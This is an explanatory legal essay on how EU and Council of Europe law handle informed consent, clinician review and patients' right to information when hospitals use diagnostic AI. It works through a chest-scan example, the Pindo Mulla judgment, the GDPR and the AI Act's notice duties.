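# Informed consent, the human in the loop and patients' rights to information in the oversight of medical AI under EU law

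## Clinical AI and the European laws that apply to it

A clinical AI system is software that infers a diagnosis, a risk, a priority or a treatment suggestion from a patient's data. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, rank emergency calls and choose between treatments. No single law governs them in the European Union. A patient whose scan is analysed by one has rights under human rights treaties, the patient law of the hospital's country and data protection law, while product safety law governs the company that sold the software. These rules contain three safeguards meant to keep people in control: the patient's informed consent, review by a clinician, and the patient's right to know how a result was produced. The safeguards developed in separate bodies of law and are poorly coordinated.

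### Three levels of automation

The most important legal difference between clinical AI systems is how much they leave to a person. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, van Kolfschooten (2024) distinguishes systems that assist, systems that decide some cases, and systems that act alone.

An assisting system makes a suggestion, which the clinician can follow or ignore. For example, one tool classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, and the clinician looks at both the photograph and the classification before making the diagnosis. Another estimates how a particular patient would do on different breast cancer treatments.

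A partially automated system decides some cases itself and refers others to a person. For example, it might sort images into positive and negative and show a clinician the original image only when the case is borderline. Van Kolfschooten also classes software that searches hospital records for possible clinical trial participants as partially automated, even though a person makes the final selection. This classification makes sense because that person never sees the records of the patients the software leaves out.

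A fully automated system acts, in principle, without any human involvement. Conventional automated insulin pumps need the patient to enter meals and exercise, whereas a fully automated AI version would learn the patient's habits from a fitness tracker, the phone's location and sensors that detect hand gestures, and use them to deliver insulin. A surgical robot that decided where to cut and made the incision itself would also be fully automated. Van Kolfschooten wrote in 2024 that full automation was not yet entirely possible. However, the level of automation depends on how a hospital organises its work as well as on what the software can do. A hospital that sent patients the output of ordinary diagnostic software without anyone reading it first would have fully automated that step.

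### A hospital that reads chest scans with AI

Suppose a hospital buys software that rates every chest scan as suspicious or normal. It could use the software in three ways. In arrangement A, the AI marks the suspicious scans and a radiologist reads every scan. In arrangement B, the AI files the scans it rates normal, and a radiologist reads only the rest. In arrangement C, the AI's result goes to the patient without a clinician seeing it first. These arrangements match van Kolfschooten's levels in order, and the hospital could use the same software in all three.

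Suppose a patient has a small tumour and the AI rates the scan normal. Under A, a radiologist still reads the scan and may find the tumour, though the lack of an AI mark could make that less likely. Under B, nobody reads the scan, so the mistake is discovered only if the patient returns with symptoms or the hospital rechecks some of the filed scans. Under C, the patient receives a reassuring letter and probably lacks the training to question it.

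If the AI instead rates a healthy patient's scan suspicious, a radiologist can dismiss the false alarm under both A and B, because B sends every suspicious scan to a person. Under C, the false alarm reaches the patient unchecked. B therefore keeps the human check on false alarms but drops it for missed disease, which is usually the more dangerous mistake when the patient has a tumour.

### What each law protects and whom it binds

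The Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) sets out the fundamental rights protected in EU law. Article 3 protects physical and mental integrity and requires "free and informed consent" in medicine. Article 7 protects private life, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 35 concerns access to health care. The Charter always binds the EU's institutions, but it binds Member States only when they are implementing EU law. Its clause on scope does not mention private companies, so the Charter affects the manufacturer of the chest-scan software mainly through EU legislation.

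The European Convention on Human Rights, which predates the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. It binds all 46 of the Council's member states, whether or not EU law applies to the case. Its Article 8 protects private life, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and national courts have worked out the core requirements of informed consent to treatment. A patient can bring a case in the Strasbourg court against a state, but not against a software company. The Convention also shapes EU law. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. As Toggenburg sets out in slides for the Academy of European Law, the EU treaties make the Convention's rights general principles of EU law.

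The Oviedo Convention of 1997, another Council of Europe treaty, applies human rights to medicine, with rules on consent, confidentiality and the quality of care. It binds only the states that have ratified it, and several EU members have not. Article 4 requires health professionals to follow professional standards when they provide care. In a report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, the Council of Europe identifies a weakness in this article, because it remains unclear whether those standards also bind the developers and manufacturers of AI systems. Article 4 plainly covers the radiologist in arrangements A and B, but in arrangement C there is no health professional between the software and the patient.

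National patient law is the first law a patient in hospital will encounter. It binds doctors and hospitals directly, and it determines what a doctor must tell a patient, when consent is valid and who may see the medical file. Details vary between countries, but van Kolfschooten finds that every Member State protects the patient's autonomy, medical data and physical integrity. Legislators have not necessarily adapted these laws to AI.

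The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people when others process their personal data, in medicine and other fields. It mainly binds the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, which in the example is the hospital. It also restricts decisions that software makes on its own. Van Kolfschooten sees a practical advantage for patients, who can complain without first going to court because independent authorities enforce the GDPR and healthcare institutions have data protection officers. But its drafters did not write it as a health law, and it fits poorly with much older national rules on medical confidentiality.

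The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers product safety. Software counts as a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, so the regulation applies to the chest-scan software. The main duties fall on the manufacturer, who must show that the device is safe and performs as intended before selling it with the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU product rules. The manufacturer also defines the device's "intended purpose" in the label, the instructions and the sales material. If the instructions describe a tool that marks scans for a radiologist who reads all of them, a hospital that moves from arrangement A to arrangement B is using the device outside its intended purpose.

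The AI Act of 2024 protects health, safety and fundamental rights against harm from AI systems. It binds the provider, the company that places a system on the market, and the deployer, which here is the hospital using it. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), a system can count as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU law already regulates (Annex I of the Act), or because it has one of the uses that the Act itself lists (Annex III). *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) places diagnostic devices that need outside certification in the first group and software that ranks emergency patients in the second. It also compares the Act with the GDPR and the Medical Device Regulation, and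 lists the Act as the only one of the three that explicitly requires human oversight. That is a fair description of how providers must build systems and deployers must run them, though the GDPR also contains a narrower right to human intervention.

Device manufacturers lobbied for the AI requirements to apply to them only through device law. They failed when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but they won a delay until August 2028 for the high-risk duties on their products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk class. The question is already open again. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would move the device rules to a different section of Annex I, which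 is the change the industry had sought. The European Parliament is due to vote on the wider device reform in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

### Why patients' rights are mostly national

The Union closely regulates medical scan software but barely regulates what radiologists must tell patients about their scans. This is because Article 168(7) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires the Union to respect the Member States' responsibility for their health policy and for organising and delivering health services and medical care. Explaining a scan to a patient is part of delivering care.

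EU law therefore affects hospitals through other legal routes. The Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* under two legal bases that both concern products: Article 114 TFEU, on the single market, and Article 168(4)(c), on the quality and safety of medicines and devices. The European Commission's overview of EU health legislation includes patients' rights, but that entry covers people who seek care across a border.

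The same boundary applies to the device rules. Under Article 1(15) of the Medical Device Regulation, Member States may still restrict certain devices to certain health professionals or require professional counselling when they are used. On a plain reading, one country could forbid arrangement C for chest scans, even though the software lawfully carries the CE mark, and another could permit it.

The Charter expressly guarantees informed consent, but it fills the gap only in part because it binds Member States only when they are implementing EU law. According to the Charter's official explanations, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reprints in *Article 51*, this means acting within the scope of Union law. The rule also covers regional authorities and public organisations, which would presumably include a public hospital. But a treaty article that merely gives the Union power to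 legislate does not make the Charter apply, according to the European e-Justice Portal. The Union must have used that power to pass a regulation or directive that the national measure implements.

The Charter can therefore apply to some of a public hospital's activities and not to others. When the hospital stores chest scans and runs them through the AI, it is applying the GDPR, so the Charter's right to data protection applies. When its radiologist explains a biopsy and asks for consent, the rules ordinarily come from national law alone, and the patient has to rely on that law or, failing that, on the European Convention. Even where the Charter does apply, it refers back to national law. Article 3 refers to consent under "the procedures laid down by law", and Article 35 grants a right to medical treatment under the conditions set by national laws and practices.

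Medical AI software must meet the same product rules throughout the EU, but what a radiologist must tell patients about it can differ between member states. Van Kolfschooten argues that the GDPR, which is the same in every member state, could reduce these differences if courts and regulators interpreted it in light of medical ethics and patients' rights. The proposal is attractive, but it depends on judges accepting that interpretation, and it stretches a data protection law to cover decisions about medical care.

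### Consent, human review and information

Informed consent is a patient's free agreement to a medical intervention after learning its purpose, nature, consequences, risks and alternatives. The requirement comes mainly from national patient law, supported by human rights treaties. It lets the patient refuse the intervention before it begins.

Human review gives a clinician the power to correct the system. In its strictest form, called human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. Arrangement A fits this description, but arrangement B does so only for scans that the AI does not file. The AI Act's requirement of human oversight is looser. People must be able to understand, monitor, disregard, override and stop a high-risk system, but a hospital might meet this requirement without having a radiologist look at every scan.

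The right to information lets a patient find out how a result was produced, which gives the patient grounds to doubt or contest it. National patient law, the GDPR and the AI Act each grant part of this right, under different conditions and against different bodies.

A hospital can have consent, human review and patient information on paper and still send home a patient with a missed tumour. The test for all three is who can stop a wrong AI output from harming a patient.

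## Consent to treatment and consent to data processing

A patient going into hospital for a lung operation may sign two consent forms on the same morning, one for the operation and one for some use of the patient's data. The two consents fall under different bodies of law, and neither can replace the other.

### Informed consent to treatment

Article 3(2)(a) of the EU Charter requires respect for a patient's free and informed consent but does not define it. FRA's *Article 3* reprints the official explanations, according to which the Charter is not intended to depart from the principles of the Oviedo Convention. Article 5 of that Convention contains a fuller rule, under which a medical intervention may take place only after the patient has received appropriate information about its purpose, nature, consequences and risks, and has freely consented. The patient may withdraw consent at any time.

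Alternatives to an intervention are mentioned in the treaty's explanatory report but not in Article 5 itself. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the report at length in *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). According to the report, "intervention" covers every medical act, including diagnosis, and the responsible health professional must give the patient objective information about the planned intervention or its alternatives. The professional must also answer the patient's questions and explain both the general risks of the procedure and any risks that come from the patient's own age or other illnesses.

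Consent is voluntary only if nobody has pressured the patient. It also requires capacity, the ability to make the decision in question. If an adult lacks capacity, a representative or a body named by law decides instead, and the patient takes part as far as possible. If an emergency makes it impossible to obtain consent, doctors may do whatever is medically necessary. Patients have the right to withdraw consent, but a surgeon need not stop halfway through an operation if stopping would seriously endanger the patient.

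These rules do not require a signature for every act. Under the explanatory report, consent to many routine procedures can be implied, as long as the patient knows enough about them. Express consent is reserved for cases such as invasive tests and treatments. A patient who lies down in a scanner after a short explanation has normally consented to the scan.

The Strasbourg court bases its consent rules on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life, which it reads as including the right to make choices about one's own body. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002) it held that treating a mentally competent adult without consent interferes with physical integrity, even if refusing the treatment might be fatal.

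### EU states outside the Oviedo Convention

In November 2025, ten of the 27 EU states were not parties to the Oviedo Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Malta had never signed it. Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden had signed but not ratified it. Together, the ten countries have about half of the EU's population.

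This matters less because national laws contain much the same rule. In Poland, for example, a doctor must explain the diagnosis, the proposed and possible methods, the consequences of using or not using them, and the prognosis (Stanek, 2025, *Medical artificial intelligence and informed consent*). Treating a patient without consent is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. The Polish statutes are more explicit about alternatives than Article 5. They also allow a doctor to withhold information in exceptional cases, when the prognosis is poor and full disclosure would harm the patient.

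The main disadvantage for patients in these ten states is that they cannot argue in court that Article 5 binds their own state as a treaty obligation. The Strasbourg court took the Oviedo Convention into account in the Spanish case partly because Spain had ratified it, so the treaty would presumably carry less weight in a case against Germany or Poland. But the court also described free and informed consent as a universally recognised rule and cited the EU Charter and a UNESCO declaration alongside Oviedo, so the core of the right does not depend on ratification.

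### *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*

Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness from the Spanish town of Soria, needed surgery for a fibroid in her womb and refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. In August 2017 she registered an advance directive, a document that records a patient's wishes in case she later cannot express them. In June 2018 she entered the Soria hospital with heavy bleeding, again refused a transfusion and signed the hospital's consent form recording her refusal. The next day the hospital sent her about 240 kilometres by ambulance to La Paz hospital in Madrid, which was known for treatment without transfusions.

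While Pindo Mulla was on her way to La Paz, three anaesthetists there faxed a duty judge to ask how to proceed. The fax did not mention her name, the signed form or the advance directive, and it wrongly stated that she had verbally rejected all types of treatment. An hour later the judge authorised whatever treatment was necessary to save her life. She arrived conscious, with the highest score on the standard coma scale, but nobody told her about the judge's decision or followed the usual consent procedure with her. She still expected a procedure to block the artery feeding the fibroid. Instead, surgeons removed her womb and gave her three transfusions, and she learned of all this the next day.

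The Grand Chamber, the court's most senior formation, unanimously found a violation of Article 8, read in the light of the right to freedom of religion, and awarded her €12,000 in damages. It confirmed that a competent adult may refuse treatment in ordinary care even when the refusal is likely to be fatal. In an emergency, the refusal must be free, clear, specific and current, and the patient must understand what it implies. Doctors or judges with reasonable grounds for doubt must make reasonable efforts to resolve it, and the duty to save life prevails only if those efforts fail. States can choose whether to make advance directives binding, but Spain had done so and therefore had to ensure that the system worked for patients who relied on it.

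The European Court of Human Rights drew further duties from its earlier cases. The Convention prescribes no particular form of consent, but under *Reyes Jimenez v. Spain* (2022) a state must follow its own law if that law requires a certain form. Under *Mayboroda v. Ukraine* (2023), states must ensure that their rules for protecting patients work in practice. *Arskaya v. Ukraine* (2013) concerned a man who died after repeatedly refusing treatment while showing signs of mental disorder. His doctors had accepted his refusals without questioning them, and the court held that states need a prompt and objective way to establish a patient's capacity when it is in doubt.

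These duties all concern how a decision is made. The court expressly declined to question the Madrid doctors' view that Pindo Mulla's life was in danger, and it repeated that errors of clinical judgment do not by themselves make a state responsible. Lesseliers (2024), in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, asks whether protecting autonomy through procedural justice is enough. The worry is fair, because on the court's reasoning the same transfusions might have been lawful if a more careful inquiry had still left real doubt about her wishes.

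One step in the reasoning seems to carry over to medical AI, although the case did not involve software. The judge lacked essential information, and nobody could supply it because neither Pindo Mulla nor anyone close to her knew about the decision. A patient who does not know that an AI system has worked from an outdated list of medicines is in a similar position. The analogy is limited, because the Spanish authorities had overridden a written refusal, which is much more serious than using a tool without mentioning it. The judgment also does not establish a duty to disclose AI.

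### Consent under the GDPR

Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to prove that the person consented. A written request must be in plain language and clearly separate from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, though withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

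Health data get extra protection under the GDPR. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. One exception, in Article 9(2)(a), is the patient's explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. Explicit consent requires an express statement from the patient, and van Kolfschooten notes that ticking a box is not enough.

A hospital usually doesn't need this consent before it runs a scan through AI software. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is special category data?* explains that explicit consent is only one of several exceptions, and hospitals normally rely on a different one. Article 9(2)(h) permits processing that is necessary for medical diagnosis, for providing care or treatment, or for managing health services, on the basis of EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. The hospital also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article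 6, but this can be a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, which don't require the patient's agreement either.

The care exception applies only if the data are processed by a professional bound by secrecy, or by someone working under that professional's responsibility (Article 9(3)). This condition protects confidentiality but does little to ensure accuracy. In the chest-scan example, a doctor bound by secrecy could be responsible for the data in all three arrangements, even in C, where no doctor looks at the scan.

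The word "necessary" is more open to argument. Radiologists diagnosed lung tumours before AI existed, so a patient might object that the software is merely convenient. A hospital would answer that the processing serves the diagnosis and that the law does not limit doctors to older methods. The hospital's answer looks stronger in arrangement A, where the software assists a radiologist who then makes the diagnosis, than it would for a tool with no proven benefit.

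Explicit consent becomes important when the hospital wants to use patient data for purposes beyond care. If it planned to send identifiable scans to the manufacturer to develop the next version of the product, it could not rely on the need to diagnose the patient. It would need explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for scientific research. Explicit consent can also permit certain solely automated decisions under Article 22. Member States may add their own conditions for health data, so a hospital may have to ask for consent in one country but not in another.

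### How the two consents differ

| | Consent to treatment | Consent to data processing |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient agrees to | A medical intervention | A specified use of personal data |
| Who must inform the patient | The responsible health professional | The controller, usually the hospital |
| Alternatives | The professional must explain them | The controller need not offer another treatment |
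| Need for it in ordinary care | Yes, though it may be implied | Usually none, because the care exception applies |
| Effect of a refusal | The intervention may not go ahead, outside narrow exceptions | The hospital may not rely on consent, but may still process the data for care |

The effect of refusal is the difference that matters most for control over AI. A patient can prevent a biopsy by refusing it, but refusing to sign a data form may have no effect, because the hospital can still run the scan through the same software under Article 9(2)(h) GDPR.

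Van Kolfschooten doubts that consent to data processing protects patients much, even when a hospital asks for it. Patients depend on the people asking, often have to agree to get proper treatment, and receive more information than they can take in. After enough forms, they stop reading. On this view, relying on the care exception is more honest than collecting signatures that patients cannot realistically withhold, but it means that data protection law gives them no veto over the use of AI in ordinary care.

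### A data form used as consent to AI diagnosis

Suppose a patient signs a hospital admission form that includes the sentence "I agree to the processing of my health data, including by automated means". An AI system later misreads the patient's chest scan. When the patient complains, the hospital replies that the patient agreed to AI diagnosis.

The reply fails under medical law. The sentence does not describe what the software does, what happens when it is wrong or how else the scan could be read. No health professional discussed any of this with the patient, and a signature is evidence of informed consent only if the patient received the information before signing.

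The form is also doubtful as consent to data processing. Automated processing of health data could mean anything from scheduling appointments to detecting tumours, so the consent is hardly specific. It is also not freely given if the hospital would have used the software without the patient's signature. In that case the hospital was relying on the care exception all along, and the form misled the patient into thinking they had a choice.

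But that doesn't mean the hospital acted unlawfully by using the AI. In arrangement A, the patient's implied consent to a chest scan probably covers the ordinary means of reading it, including software that assists a radiologist, so the form is unnecessary. Stanek compares such assistance to replacing an old X-ray machine with a newer model. Patients who agree to a scan generally assume that a doctor will look at it, so the comparison is much less convincing for arrangement C, and the form is inadequate there.

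### Surgery after an AI has ranked the options

Now suppose the hospital finds a small lung tumour. A second AI system compares the patient's record with those of earlier patients and ranks surgery first, radiotherapy second and monitoring third. The surgeon recommends surgery and explains its risks, and the patient agrees without knowing about the ranking. Stanek would call this system advisory because it contributes to the choice of treatment. He finds the existing rules on information and consent much harder to apply to advisory systems than to assistive ones.

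Whether the surgeon had to mention the AI is a separate question from whether the patient understood the operation. If the surgeon fairly described all three options and their risks for this patient, the patient knew everything that Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention and its explanatory report expressly list, and the consent is probably valid. Surgeons also draw on textbooks, guidelines and conversations with colleagues, and they do not usually tell patients about each one.

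The case changes if the ranking affected what the surgeon said. If the surgeon discussed only surgery because the software had ranked it far ahead, the patient never heard about radiotherapy. The consent is then defective because the doctor left out an alternative, and the patient could make the same complaint if a colleague's advice had caused the omission.

Software that ranks treatments needs a criterion, which might be expected survival. An elderly patient might accept a somewhat higher risk of recurrence to avoid a long recovery from surgery. If the surgeon presents the top-ranked option as the best one, the patient may mistake a value judgment for a medical fact. Doctors also make this mistake without software, but a doctor who has weighed the options personally can explain the reasons for the choice, whereas one who has adopted a ranking may not know them. The duty to explain alternatives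 addresses this problem only if the surgeon compares them on more than the criterion used in the ranking.

### Consent as a form of oversight

One could argue that informed consent is already a kind of human oversight. It takes place before the intervention, when harm is still avoidable. The decision lies with the patient, who has the most to lose and does not share the hospital's interest in speed or cost. To obtain consent, a doctor must also give reasons for a recommendation, and a doctor who cannot explain why the software favours surgery may look at the case again. Patients know things that their records lack. A patient who hears that a recommendation assumes normal kidney function can point out if that assumption is wrong.

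This argument holds for some errors in a system's input data but is much weaker for errors in its output. A patient can refuse a biopsy but cannot see whether the shadow on the scan is a tumour, so the refusal does not correct the system's errors. Suppose the AI's results lead a hospital to offer biopsies to 100 patients, of whom 20 are healthy, and 10 of the 100 refuse. If the refusals are unrelated to who is ill, one would expect two of the ten to avoid a needless procedure and eight to leave a real disease uninvestigated.

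Informed consent is even harder to obtain when an AI system is opaque. In its earlier report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, the Council of Europe calls the difficulty of explaining how systems turn inputs into outputs a "fundamental challenge for informed consent". Patients might need to know how the system produced a result, how its makers tested it and who supervises it. When the AI supplies the clinical expertise, the task of explaining it seems to pass from the doctor to the manufacturer, whom the patient never meets. Van Kolfschooten gives the example of cancer medicine that AI matches to a patient's molecular profile, where the result may depend on thousands of variables.

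Defenders of consent can reply that all this judges it by the wrong standard, because its purpose is to protect autonomy, including the right to refuse good treatment for reasons that a doctor finds mistaken. Pindo Mulla's doctors may well have saved her life, and the court still found a violation. Even a perfectly accurate AI would not make consent unnecessary, because accuracy does not settle what a patient wants. This seems correct, and it is a strong reason to keep consent in hospitals that rely heavily on AI. But defenders who argue this way concede the point about oversight, because if consent matters even when the AI is right, it is not mainly a way of finding out when the AI is wrong.

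Supporters of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the evidence and the patient's preferences together, have a more ambitious reply. The Council of Europe's *Report on the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) recommends requiring doctors and patients to seek explanations of how and why AI systems arrive at their outputs, from the providers if necessary. It calls for patients to be told about the logic, scope and consequences of a system's recommendation. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, similarly stress patients' growing role in their own care, including their ability to refuse it or ask for further medical advice. They accept that opaque systems can erode autonomy, but argue that wider access to AI can also strengthen it.

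Such a conversation could expose a bad recommendation, particularly if the patient asks for a second opinion and the second doctor examines the scan without seeing the AI's result. The patient's questions would prompt the check, but finding the error would depend mostly on the doctor. A doctor who has no time to look at the scan, or who trusts the software too much, will pass its mistake on to the patient, even if the explanation is clear and sympathetic.

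The conversation about consent also has to take place. Doctors seek consent when they propose an intervention, such as a biopsy or an operation, and if the software misses a tumour in arrangement B, they propose none. The patient then has no treatment to refuse and no consultation at which to ask about the scan.

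## Whether patients must be told that AI is used in their care

Even when a patient's consent to an operation is valid, lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether the surgeon should also have mentioned the AI system that ranked it first. The usual argument for telling the patient is short:

1. A doctor must tell a patient whatever is material to the patient's decision.
2. The use of AI is material to that decision.
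3. Therefore, a doctor must tell a patient about the use of AI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Critics have mostly disputed that the use of AI is material, but the duty to disclose everything material is also less certain than it sounds.

### What doctors have to disclose

Information is material when it matters to a person deciding whether to accept a test or treatment. Legal systems differ on whose judgment determines this. According to Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would tell a patient, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would expect to hear. The United Kingdom has a broader version of the patient standard. Its Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015) that a risk is material if it would probably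 matter to a reasonable person in the patient's situation, or if the doctor should realise that it matters to this patient.

The duty to disclose in *Montgomery* covers risks and alternatives, not everything that is material to a patient. Pruski doubts that a patient's dislike of AI amounts to a risk of the procedure. If a robot could operate as safely as a surgeon, it would also be unclear whether the two were different treatment options. A doctor might therefore have no legal duty to mention AI, even to a patient who would refuse it on principle.

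Statutes in the EU often list what a doctor must explain, and British judgments do not bind courts there. *Informed Consent for the Use of AI* (Wałdoch, 2024) gives the example of Belgium, where the list includes the purpose, urgency, risks, alternatives and cost of a procedure, and other circumstances that the patient or the doctor considers important. Wałdoch summarises work on Belgian law by Wannes Buelens, who concludes that doctors need not mention AI because it is a tool like a scalpel or an MRI scanner, and doctors do not tell patients about every tool. That is reasonable if the patient has never raised the subject. But if a patient has said that AI matters to them, the reference to circumstances the patient considers important seems to require the doctor to address it.

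### AI as one of a doctor's many sources

The best-known argument against the claim that AI is material comes from the American legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020). As Wałdoch summarises the argument, Cohen imagines the reasoning of a typical doctor choosing a surgical technique. It would include vague memories of lectures, the habits of colleagues from the doctor's training, recent journal articles and the results of the last 30 patients. The doctor can leave all of this out without violating the law on informed consent, so if an AI suggestion is one more source of this kind, the doctor can leave that out too. Cohen draws this conclusion for most, but not all, cases under US law.

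Cohen also considers the patient standard and compares AI with drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients trust their doctors, and doctors trust approved drugs. If doctors could trust AI to the same degree, patients would not need to know about it to give informed consent. This would require approval procedures and performance measures as good as those for drugs. The European counterpart to FDA approval would be the CE mark. Another difficulty with the comparison is that patients usually know they are taking a drug, even if they do not know how it works.

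Pruski finds Cohen's arguments persuasive and takes a similar view for the UK's National Health Service, arguing that existing consent standards are adequate and that testing and regulating AI protects patients better than a burdensome consent process would. The exception is decisions made without meaningful human input, where Pruski holds that clinicians must disclose the AI's role.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, has raised a practical objection to disclosure. In its *Report on the impact of AI on the ‘patient-doctor’ relationship* (2024), a response to a Council of Europe draft, CPME pointed out that doctors cannot always separate AI from the rest of a system. If a scanner uses AI to sharpen its images, doctors may be unable to switch that function off. Discussing each such component separately would take up much of a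 consultation and tell patients little that they could use.

Cohen's comparison works as long as the doctor weighs the AI's output along with everything else. A radiologist in arrangement A who reads the scan and then looks at the AI's mark is treating the mark much like a colleague's opinion. The comparison fails for a surgeon who adopts a ranking without weighing it, and in arrangement C, where no doctor's reasoning is involved.

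### Reasons to treat AI differently

Defenders of disclosure point to features of AI that lectures and journals lack, such as opacity. Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, examine IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Without a physician's oversight, it recommends either a visit to a specialist or another check in 12 months. A radiologist can justify a diagnosis by pointing to an area on the X-ray, but a general practitioner who uses IDx-DR cannot do the equivalent.

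*Regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the doctor-patient relationship* (Fasan, 2025) attributes to A. J. London the reply that human doctors do not take patients through the logical steps of their thinking either. This seems right up to a point. Opacity alone does not change the risks and benefits that a patient has to weigh. It matters mainly because a doctor who cannot see the grounds for a result will find it harder to notice that the result is wrong.

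The software's error rates are more directly relevant to the patient's decision. According to Ursin and colleagues, IDx-DR detects 87.2% of patients who have the eye disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90.7% of those who don't (its specificity). If 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes had the disease, the software would miss about 26 of them and send about 74 people without the disease to a specialist. A patient could use these figures to choose between the software and a direct appointment with a specialist, but would also need to know how often specialists make mistakes.

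Average figures can also hide large differences between patients. Ursin and colleagues report that IDx-DR performed well across sex, race and ethnicity in a group of 819 people, but that many developers train similar software on image collections that do not reflect human diversity. A patient from a group with few images in the training data may face a higher risk of error than the published average suggests. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor who knew of this weakness in a product would probably have to disclose it, which is much more specific than telling the patient that the hospital uses AI.

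A notice saying "we use AI" would not reveal who has a financial interest in a patient's treatment. A review of medical ethics, *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship* (2025), describes hypothetical software that predicts how long seriously ill patients will live and selects those who should stay at home, using criteria shaped by hidden financial interests. Wałdoch is concerned that software could favour treatments that benefit its manufacturer or the hospital. Patients would certainly want to know about such an interest, just as they would want to know if a surgeon received a payment for every operation.

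The absence of a human reader is different because it changes what the patient has agreed to. Pruski gives an example from English law. A patient who consents to surgery may assume that a qualified practitioner will perform it. If the surgeon lets a skilled vet operate instead, the vet may be liable for battery, meaning unlawful touching, even if the operation goes perfectly. Software that reads a scan does not touch the patient, so the patient could not sue for battery. But the same reasoning about the scope of consent applies to a patient who expects a radiologist to read the scan, however accurate the software is.

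Ursin and colleagues reviewed the literature on AI diagnosis and listed eight items that doctors should disclose. The first, which they call the most controversial, is the lack of a physician's oversight. The others are the system's input and output data, how the system learned, the risk of cyberattack, the risk of bias, the risk of wrong results, the right to a second opinion from a doctor, and any further use of the patient's data. The list is thorough but would be hard to cover in a short appointment, and several items would mean little to a patient whose radiologist reads every scan.

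### Disclosure for the sake of honesty

Some authors would require disclosure even if AI made no difference to the patient's decision. Ursin and colleagues believe failing to disclose AI use is unethical because it "may amount to a form of deceit". The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, which Pruski quotes, recommends including machine learning in the consent process. It acknowledges that there is no precedent for seeking consent to the use of a technology in diagnosis or treatment, but warns that not telling patients could damage public trust. The 2025 ethics review says doctors should inform patients openly and in good time, partly to prevent a new paternalism based on the idea that "computers know best".

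Silence is deceptive when it leaves someone with a false belief that the silent person has reason to correct. Patients in arrangements A and B believe that a radiologist will read their scans, which is true in A but false for those patients in B whose scans the AI files. The charge of deceit is therefore much more convincing for B and C than for A, so honesty and materiality support roughly the same conclusion.

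A Polish white paper on AI in clinical practice, which hospitals and an industry coalition wrote as self-regulation in 2022, offers a compromise. Wałdoch reports that it ties disclosure to how important the AI is to the patient's care. A doctor need not mention a smart thermometer used during a transplant, but if the AI significantly affects the process or nature of the service, the patient must know and understand this. The white paper also requires disclosure when a doctor agrees with an AI's choice of treatment and passes it on. Wałdoch supports this test and would add the eight items only where it is met.

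The test matches the reasons for disclosure well, but doctors may find it difficult to apply. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark before reading a scan may not know how much it influenced the reading. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would lead doctors to underestimate the AI's effect in the cases where it was greatest. Requiring disclosure every time AI is used avoids this problem but produces many notices that change nothing.

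### The AI Act's two notice duties

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Fasan points out that this duty covers only the systems listed in Annex III, while diagnostic software normally falls under Annex I. The AI Act therefore gives patients no right to know that a doctor used AI in their diagnosis.

Annex III does cover the ranking of emergency patients, as well as software that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for health services. Oddly, this means that someone who calls an ambulance has a right to know that AI helped to rank the call, while someone with two weeks to think about a chest scan has no such right under the Act. The caller can't do anything about the ranking at the time, but can use the information to complain later.

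Article 50(1) applies to AI systems that interact directly with people, whatever their level of risk. Providers must design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Fasan's examples are chatbots that give medical advice or monitor a patient's health. In arrangement A, the chest-scan software interacts with the radiologist, so Article 50(1) does not require the patient to be told about it. Even in arrangement C, a letter with the result is probably not an interaction, because the patient cannot respond to it. If the hospital added a chatbot to answer questions about the letter, the patient would have to be told that the chatbot was AI, but not that AI had read the scan.

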